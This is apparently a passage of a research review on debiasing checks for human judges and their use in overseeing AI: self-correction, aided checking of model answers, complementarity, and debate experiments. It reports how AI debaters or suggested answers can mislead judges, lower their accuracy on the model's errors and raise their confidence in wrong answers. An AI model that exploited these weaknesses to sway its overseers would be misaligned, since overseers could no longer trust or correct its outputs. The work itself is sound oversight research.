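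Background knowledge may sometimes prevent a reasoning error, as asking a question can. In a preliminary experiment, Mascarenhas and Koralus told people that some pilot writes poems and that John is a pilot, and a statistically significant number wrongly concluded that John writes poems. The effect was not significant when the premises were that some student smokes and that John is a student. The researchers suspected that people could easily picture a student who doesn't smoke.

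Psychologists at Princeton tested a reminder more directly, on 17 students. In many of the problems, one of two statements was true and the other false, and people tend to picture only what is true. Halfway through, one group received a worked example and an instruction to check each answer against the relationship between the statements. That group's accuracy on the misleading questions rose from 13% to 38%, while the other group's fell from 16% to 8%. The same kind of instruction had failed in a preliminary online version, probably because participants did not follow it closely.

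### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs causes several biases. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in all. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters murder. In the other, people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

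Some participants were told to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study's methods the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Others were told only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction to consider the opposite reduced bias more. People told to be fair may well have tried, but they had no specific step to follow.

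The same strategy helps against anchoring. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. Listing arguments against that price reduced its effect. In their second study, the counterarguments shifted estimates by about the same amount whatever the suggested price was. Counterarguments would presumably also shift people away from a suggested price that was right.

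Listing more counterarguments can make a bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was predictable, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). People who listed ten ways the event could have turned out differently showed more of this bias than people who listed two. Thinking of ten is hard, and participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes were unlikely.

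### Training the judge in advance

A check that judges must remember to use depends on training, and early training had little success. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) attribute this partly to people failing to recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar setting. For instance, physicians, like patients, change their preference between equivalent treatments when the treatments are described by mortality rates instead of survival rates.

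Morewedge and colleagues tested a single training session in which participants either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The training covered three biases in each of two experiments, including confirmation bias in one and anchoring in the other. Game players also made decisions, saw how biased those decisions had been, and practised. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% when the researchers tested participants again 8 or 12 weeks later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

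Those results come from test problems, and people may reason differently when nobody has told them that bias is the subject. Sellier et al. (2019) therefore gave one of the games to 290 business students either before or after an unannounced case in one of their courses, depending on the course timetable. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to the abstract, quoted in *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (Bownds, 2019), students who trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the hypothesis they were testing.

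Trained students chose the better solution more often, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* presents this as reassurance that training doesn't make people overcorrect. But the better solution in this case went against the favoured hypothesis, so a student who had simply become contrary would have chosen it too. A test of overcorrection would need cases in which the favoured hypothesis is right.

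The average benefit across many programmes is smaller. *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 students found a small but statistically significant improvement. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers call the effects modest. Training on a range of biases helped most, according to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025).

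Longer practice may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) studied a semester of training in which students learned rules of good reasoning and practised recognising situations where people tend not to apply them. They showed less bias than students in other philosophy classes on four of the five rules. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted for up to 16 months. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss.

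### Surgeons, intelligence analysts and forensic examiners

Institutions often build checks into the work instead of relying on memory. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has staff pause at set points to confirm 19 items aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared about 3,700 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist with about 4,000 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

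Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist but saw almost none of the earlier improvement. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

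Several things could explain the difference. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the original hospitals, so there was less to gain. The original hospitals had volunteered, and research teams helped them introduce the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported near-complete use, but staff could have ticked the form without stopping to listen. The Ontario data are also compatible with a modest benefit, of up to about a fifth fewer deaths. A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals randomised the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the checklist can reduce complications, but requiring hospitals to use it doesn't guarantee that it will.

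Intelligence agencies teach a check called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists hypotheses along one side of a table and evidence along the other, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This should counter confirmation bias because it directs attention to evidence against every hypothesis, including the one the analyst preferred at the start.

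Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a task with a known probabilistic answer. The trained analysts did not follow all its steps. The evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. One possible reason is that the technique's table records whether evidence fits a hypothesis but has no obvious place for how likely the hypothesis was beforehand.

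Forensic laboratories can hide biasing information from examiners instead of asking them to resist its influence. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave DNA evidence from a real rape case to 17 examiners who knew nothing about the case. The original examiners, who knew about the other evidence, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 reached the same conclusion, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive.

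The comparison is only suggestive, because the original examiners also came from a different laboratory. The 17 also disagreed widely among themselves, so hiding the context did not remove every source of error. Still, unlike the other checks, hiding information doesn't depend on the examiner's effort or self-knowledge. It is harder to use when the same information is both biasing and relevant. Some laboratories deal with this by having examiners record their analysis of the crime-scene trace before they see the suspect's sample.

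### Do the same checks work on language models?

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica turned the idea of restoring alternatives into a prompt. They gave an OpenAI model problems on which it had already made a predicted mistake and told it to list the premises, turn each into a question, treat the questions as possible alternatives, and reason step by step while keeping track of them. In a control prompt, they asked only for step-by-step reasoning.

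| Model | Mistakes retested | Corrected by step-by-step prompt | Corrected by alternatives prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 8 | 7 |

Only the difference for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. The experiment also used only problems the models had got wrong, so it can't show how many right answers the prompt would have made wrong.

The form of the question mattered too. GPT-4 produced a predicted fallacy on 34% of all problems when asked what conclusion followed, but endorsed one on only 20% when asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because a judge usually has a conclusion to check.

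Reversing the premises takes even less work. In the study by Richardson and colleagues, it corrected between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies, and the share had no obvious relation to the model's strength. These percentages aren't comparable with the human ones, because they are shares of mistakes, not of all answers. Even so, if a judge model's verdict changes with the order of the premises, the change is a useful warning, whichever verdict is right.

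Longer reasoning is a less specific check, and its effects are less predictable. Small amounts of extra thinking did not reduce the biases that Kraishan measured. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks, constructed to expose failures, on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Claude models, for example, became more distracted by irrelevant details. Longer reasoning helps on many other tasks, especially in mathematics and programming. But if the extra steps build on the original mistake, they can make it more elaborate without correcting it.

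Self-review has a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to look for problems in their answers to school mathematics questions and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%.

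That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the models could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. They could often produce a better answer once they knew the first was wrong, but they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. Such outside feedback is available in some real tasks, such as programming, where a failed test reveals an error, but it is usually missing on fuzzy tasks, where nobody has the correct answer.

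Models can also learn to review themselves better. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a Gemini model on pairs of attempts at mathematics problems. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model had no outside feedback when it revised its answers, but the training relied on problems with known answers, so it is unclear whether the skill carries over to tasks without them.

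In some cases, a model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. This suggests that separating the reviewer from the author may help even when both are the same model. These models are well behind the systems of late 2026, so the exact rates probably no longer apply.

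### How well do the three conditions explain the results?

The first condition, that a check must interrupt the step that causes the error, fits the experiments of Lord and colleagues. Their participants needed to imagine the opposite result, and telling them to do so worked better than telling them to be fair. The GPT-4 result fits less well, because the alternatives prompt targeted the step that supposedly caused the fallacy but did no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's mistakes may have had another cause, or the ordinary prompt may have happened to interrupt the same step, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

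Knowledge explains why GPT-3.5 improved when it had outside information about its errors but not when it had to find them alone. It doesn't explain the gambler's fallacy in the study by Bishop et al., where a semester of teaching and practice didn't help. Forensic examiners also don't need special knowledge to benefit from not seeing a suspect's confession. The knowledge condition applies mainly to checks that require the judge to produce something, such as a counterargument.

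The Princeton experiments fit the third condition, since the reminder worked in the laboratory but failed online, where people apparently did not follow it. The hindsight bias study is a clear exception, because people who listed ten alternatives carried out more of the check than those who listed two, yet ended up more biased. The intelligence analysts are a mixed case, because skipped steps could explain why the technique did not help them, but not why it might have made their judgments worse.

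The explanation is therefore useful but incomplete, and it is easy to defend once the results are known. Anyone disappointed by the Ontario results can say that the surgical teams did not really use the checklist. To test that claim, observers would have to record how teams used the checklist before knowing the outcomes. A trial of a new oversight check could record whether judges performed each step and test beforehand whether they knew enough to perform it.

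### False alarms and misplaced confidence

A check that makes judges more suspicious can also make them reject good work. Let $e$ be the share of verdicts that are wrong without the check, $c$ the share of those that the check corrects, and $s$ the share of right verdicts that it spoils. The check improves accuracy only if

$$ec>(1-e)s,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad e>\frac{s}{c+s}$$

Suppose a check corrects 40% of wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of right ones. It then helps only judges who are wrong more than about 11% of the time. It would lower a 30% error rate to 21.5%, but raise a 5% error rate to 7.75%. This probably partly explains why self-review hurt GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 in mathematics. Only 4.5% of GPT-4's initial answers were wrong, so there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

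So the same check can be worth using on hard questions and harmful on easy ones. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse than the other. A laboratory might accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous plan, but not when checking thousands of routine answers. Studies that retest only mistakes, like the experiment with the alternatives prompt, measure $c$ but not $s$. The Princeton study did include ordinary questions, and the instructed group's accuracy on them fell from 96% to 88% while the other group's rose from 92% to 100%. With 17 students, that could easily be chance, but researchers need to measure this kind of harm.

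Checks also take time, which gives a busy reviewer a reason to skip them.

A judge's confidence is harder to correct than the verdict. The Princeton students got most of the misleading questions wrong, yet their average confidence ratings were above 5 on a 7-point scale throughout. Completing a checklist could make both the judge and anyone who relies on the verdict even more confident.

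## Do simple aids make people better judges of AI answers?

People who check an AI system's answer have usually read it first, and they often know that the system is right most of the time. An aid therefore has to help someone who already leans towards agreeing. Researchers have tried arguments for both sides, lists of points to look up, critiques and summaries of evidence. Several of these aids helped people accept right answers but did little to help them reject wrong ones.

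Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to act on the system's bad advice. Confirmation bias can then make the mistake harder to correct, because a judge who believes the model's answer tends to overlook evidence against it.

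### Why simple deference is the baseline

As in open consultancy, a judge who accepts every answer gets the same score as the model. If a person with an aid can't beat that score, the person's checking hasn't made the verdicts more accurate. Comparing aided people with unaided people makes the aid look much better. Many studies have found that AI advice improves people's decisions, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the AI was often more accurate than the people, who could have improved just by following it every time.

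*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these systems were far weaker than current ones, and the average loss was no longer detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

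*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later randomised trials in which doctors did better with AI help than with ordinary resources. Again, neither trial showed that doctors with AI help did better than the AI alone.

### Questioning the model

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested two simple aids meant to reduce deference. In a preliminary study, they gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again, without looking anything up elsewhere. They knew that the model was usually right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

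Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's 75%:

| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after questioning the model | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Always agreeing with the model | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Participants corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but rejected roughly 100 of its right ones. That could still be better than deferring to the model if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

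Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations that ended in a correction. In 40 of them, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. So participants corrected only about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers through skilful questioning. Such questioning may work less well on newer models, which could be wrong without contradicting themselves.

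Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, to make them consider the opposite. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. In an unplanned analysis, these participants were significantly more accurate on questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on questions it got right. This result needs replication because each person saw only one question the model got wrong. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, which made up a quarter of the total, accuracy on them would be about 16 points higher.

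### Researching the answer online

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and a way to check the facts. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

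The guidance did not help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, and the groups did not differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In the first wave of 67 people, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave, in which the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and let people stop early. Ten people who saw no AI answer also averaged 73%, though their scores ranged widely. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

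Poor guidance was one reason for the failure. Experts reviewed the suggested questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they judged only 55% helpful.

More worryingly, participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research than before. Their confidence in its right answers also rose, by a larger amount. Many participants took a lack of contradicting evidence as support. One who could not follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

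Finding nothing against an answer is a reason to trust it a little more, so a rise in confidence doesn't always show bias. But research should lower confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose that a judge starts out 75% confident in the model, and that research turns up a contradiction for half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the judge finds no contradiction, confidence should rise to

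$$\frac{0.75\times0.95}{0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.5}\approx 85\%$$

If the judge finds one, confidence should fall to about 23%. Half of the wrong answers end up in each group, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 54%.

It rose in the experiment. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible. With only 12 problems, the rise could also have come from online sources that were unusually unhelpful or misleading on those problems.

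### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found a large benefit from simply talking to a model. Their design, called sandwiching, used a model that was better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about long stories, with only five minutes for each.

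On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best 66%, and people using the model 75%. On the stories, the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. The results come from only eight people, four on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others who beat the model without help, because the study design required participants who knew less than the model.

Participants credited their exam results to how they questioned the model. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, or put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation, that participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and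 they did best when they asked the model nothing. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

That strategy can produce a large gain even if nobody ever notices a mistake by the model. Suppose that a person feels sure about 40 of 100 four-option questions and gets 38 of those right. On the other 60, the person guesses when working alone, for a total score of about 53, but accepts the model's answer when it is available. If the model is equally accurate on both sets of questions, the results are:

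| Model's accuracy | Person and model together | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 77.6% | +11.6 points |
| 90% | 92.0% | +2.0 points |
| 95% | 95.0% | 0 |
| 99% | 97.4% | −1.6 points |

The first row is close to what Bowman and colleagues found. More generally, if $k$ is the share of questions on which the person feels sure, $c$ is the person's accuracy on them and $m$ is the model's accuracy on the same questions, the gain over the model is

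$$k(c-m)$$

The gain disappears once the model is as accurate as the person on the questions the person feels sure about. If the model is more accurate than the person on those questions, the person's confidence makes the result worse.

The reanalysis does not prove that participants used this strategy, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. The strategy also cannot explain the improvement on the stories, because participants could not have known the answers beforehand. For the stories, they often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of turns and accuracy on that task. The story results are therefore better evidence that people can check a model, at least when they have a reliable source.

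### When can a person and a model beat both?

Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone. If the final answer is always either the person's or the model's, complementarity requires that the two make mistakes on different items and that someone can tell whose answer to trust on each item.

Shi and colleagues measured how much room there is for this on their oversight questions. Committees of people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, which they call the opportunity. The reverse was true on 15.5%, which they call the risk. Suppose that a rule for choosing between the answers picks the people's on a share $s$ of the opportunity items and a share $r$ of the risk items. Sonnet's own accuracy was 65.3%, so the combined accuracy is

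$$65.3\%+12.7\%\times s-15.5\%\times r$$

A perfect rule ($s=1$, $r=0$) would reach 78.0%, far above what the people or Sonnet scored alone. A rule with $s=0.5$ and $r=0.4$ would gain less than 0.2 points, because the correct model answers it rejected would almost cancel out the errors it fixed. Lowering $r$ to 0.1 with the same $s$ would raise the gain to almost 5 points.

Finding a good enough rule has been difficult. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, models, aids and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the model.

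An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), sent questions to people or to GPT-5-mini according to their confidence. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. On tasks that involved spotting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

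Google DeepMind had more success with fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

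That gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Still, unlike the other two studies, this one had a confidence measure that reliably identified cases where people did better.

### Should judges see evidence or verdicts?

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before those results were ready, Bridgers (2024) described a problem the Google DeepMind team was trying to solve. An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate on the questions the assistant gets wrong. Jain and colleagues then tested nine versions of their assistant on the low-confidence sentences. Some versions showed only search results or quotations from websites, while others added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

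Only the version that showed search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who saw it did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Adding both the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. With the quotations, a majority vote of raters was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences brought accuracy across all sentences to 91.3%.

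Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because the aided votes came from a later round open to previous participants. In a further round, the individual accuracy of unaided raters had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped raters, and the version that showed everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An aid that helps new raters may therefore need replacing once they gain experience.

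The other two studies used aids that showed people candidate answers. Xu and colleagues showed the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, and Shi and colleagues showed up to three. Shi and colleagues also tried splitting each task into parts. The model filled in the parts it was confident about, and the rater did the rest. The table gives the change in people's accuracy compared with having no aid:

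| Aid | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |
| Up to three likeliest answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Task split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

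The large losses in the last two rows matter most for oversight. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help but only 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's suggestions. Overall accuracy barely fell, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so most of the damage doesn't show in the total. Committees also became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, falling from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with split tasks.

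The difference between the studies may come from the questions. The first two rows cover only items on which the model was unsure, while Shi and colleagues included many that it answered confidently but wrongly. Those errors are probably harder to spot. Their comparison also does not establish that the aids caused the changes, and on two datasets the assistants could not search the web, although the models used for comparison could.

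Splitting a task can also leave out the question that matters. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break up conversations that might contain deception, it produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Accuracy on those tasks did not improve.

### Can critiques preserve independent judgment?

A critique gives the judge possible flaws to check, so it should counter the tendency to agree. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, outperformed individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone. A critic that reports more real problems also tends to invent more, so someone has to separate the real ones from the invented ones. People can help if they are good at dismissing invented flaws, even if they could not have found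 the real ones themselves.

Critiques can also make judges' ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four people, the narrower spread could be chance, but anchoring on the critique would also produce it. If the four people did anchor on the critique, their agreement is much less informative about the paper's quality.

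Jain and colleagues cite evidence that having judges record their own answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave a first estimate, and many still moved towards the model's wrong answers. They knew little about the subjects, so recording a first estimate could not preserve much independent knowledge.

Feedback may do more for such judges, because it lets them learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. AI explanations were associated with better team performance when participants found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not be the cause. Bowman and colleagues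 showed participants the right answer after every question, but accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

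## Does debate correct human judges or mislead them?

The aids in the last section mostly left people to find a model's mistakes with help from the same model. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for pointing out those mistakes. Human judges often do better after a debate, but a debater can also sway their verdicts through presentation alone.

### What debate asks of the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the debate method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is a debater's best strategy for winning. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting, not as a theorem.

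A lie fails in a debate only if the opponent finds a refutation and the judge accepts it. If the opponent finds a refutation 90% of the time and the judge accepts a sound one 60% of the time, the lie fails only 54% of the time, and even a perfect opponent could raise that only to 60%. The judge also has to reject bad objections to true statements, or a liar could win by raising such objections.

Irving and colleagues were particularly worried about belief bias. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the refutation may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The rules may also feel unnatural because, to keep debates short, they require a debater to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. The judge may still believe a more emotional argument that nobody answered. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*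 (2019), a compelling lie could defeat the right answer on questions such as which immigration policy is better.

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog but the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully. A revealed pixel was always genuine, so the judge could get some evidence that neither debater could fake.

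### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first experiments with written arguments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to argue for a right and a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

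Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, could read a science-fiction story. The judges could ask questions but saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

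In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI debaters argue over questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the possible answers. Software verified the debaters' quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

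The judges in these two experiments couldn't read the text themselves, so any exchange that brought out the right passages could help them a lot. Hiding a text also leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, so the results are weak evidence about judges who can't follow the argument. The judges also had few mistaken beliefs to correct. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident in an answer. Even so, in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

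### Judges who begin with a wrong belief

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges who were often wrong at the start (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments.

The researchers first asked each participant a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They used the answers to balance the groups, aiming for about half of the judges to start from a wrong general belief. Where one side was too large, a script removed some of its members at random. The final split between right and wrong beliefs was 47 to 45 for debate but a less even 48 to 32 for consultancy.

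Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the country paid for exploratory research and gave up. In debate, participants read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In consultancy, they questioned a single copy. Each person judged only one exchange.

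| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, and the small loss from consultancy was not. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong corrected themselves, and only four of the 38 who started out right gave up their answer. If the debates had only confused judges into guessing, the group's accuracy would still have risen, because it started below 50%, but about half of the 38 would have ended up wrong.

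Final accuracy was still only 57.6%, a score that 92 judges could easily get by guessing, and judges who started from the wrong general belief reached only 44.4%. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

The choice of statements may also have favoured the honest debater. In all ten topics, the true general statement is that something has been achieved, such as the discovery of planets around other stars. The honest debater could name real examples, such as Concorde, while the dishonest one had to explain them away. Debate might help less when the truth is that something has not happened.

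Judges' confidence after a debate partly predicted whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with people who had read debates before a group discussion. Of this pooled group, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or above. Only 27.6% were that confident, so a developer who used only their verdicts would discard most of the data. Confidence rose more in consultancy than in debate, although accuracy in consultancy did not improve.

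### Why some AI judges got worse

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models already knew most of the answers:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
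| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy in consultancy as in debate.

Claude Sonnet 4 and the human judges differed less than the totals suggest. The model abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers (10.5%), the same proportion as the humans, who abandoned four of 38. It corrected five of its 28 wrong answers (18%), while the humans corrected 35% of theirs. Even at the human rate, it would have corrected only about ten answers while losing 17. The humans therefore gained partly because they had proportionally more mistakes to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4 and improved.

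The researchers also instructed models to hold a wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs.

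### Judges with strong beliefs

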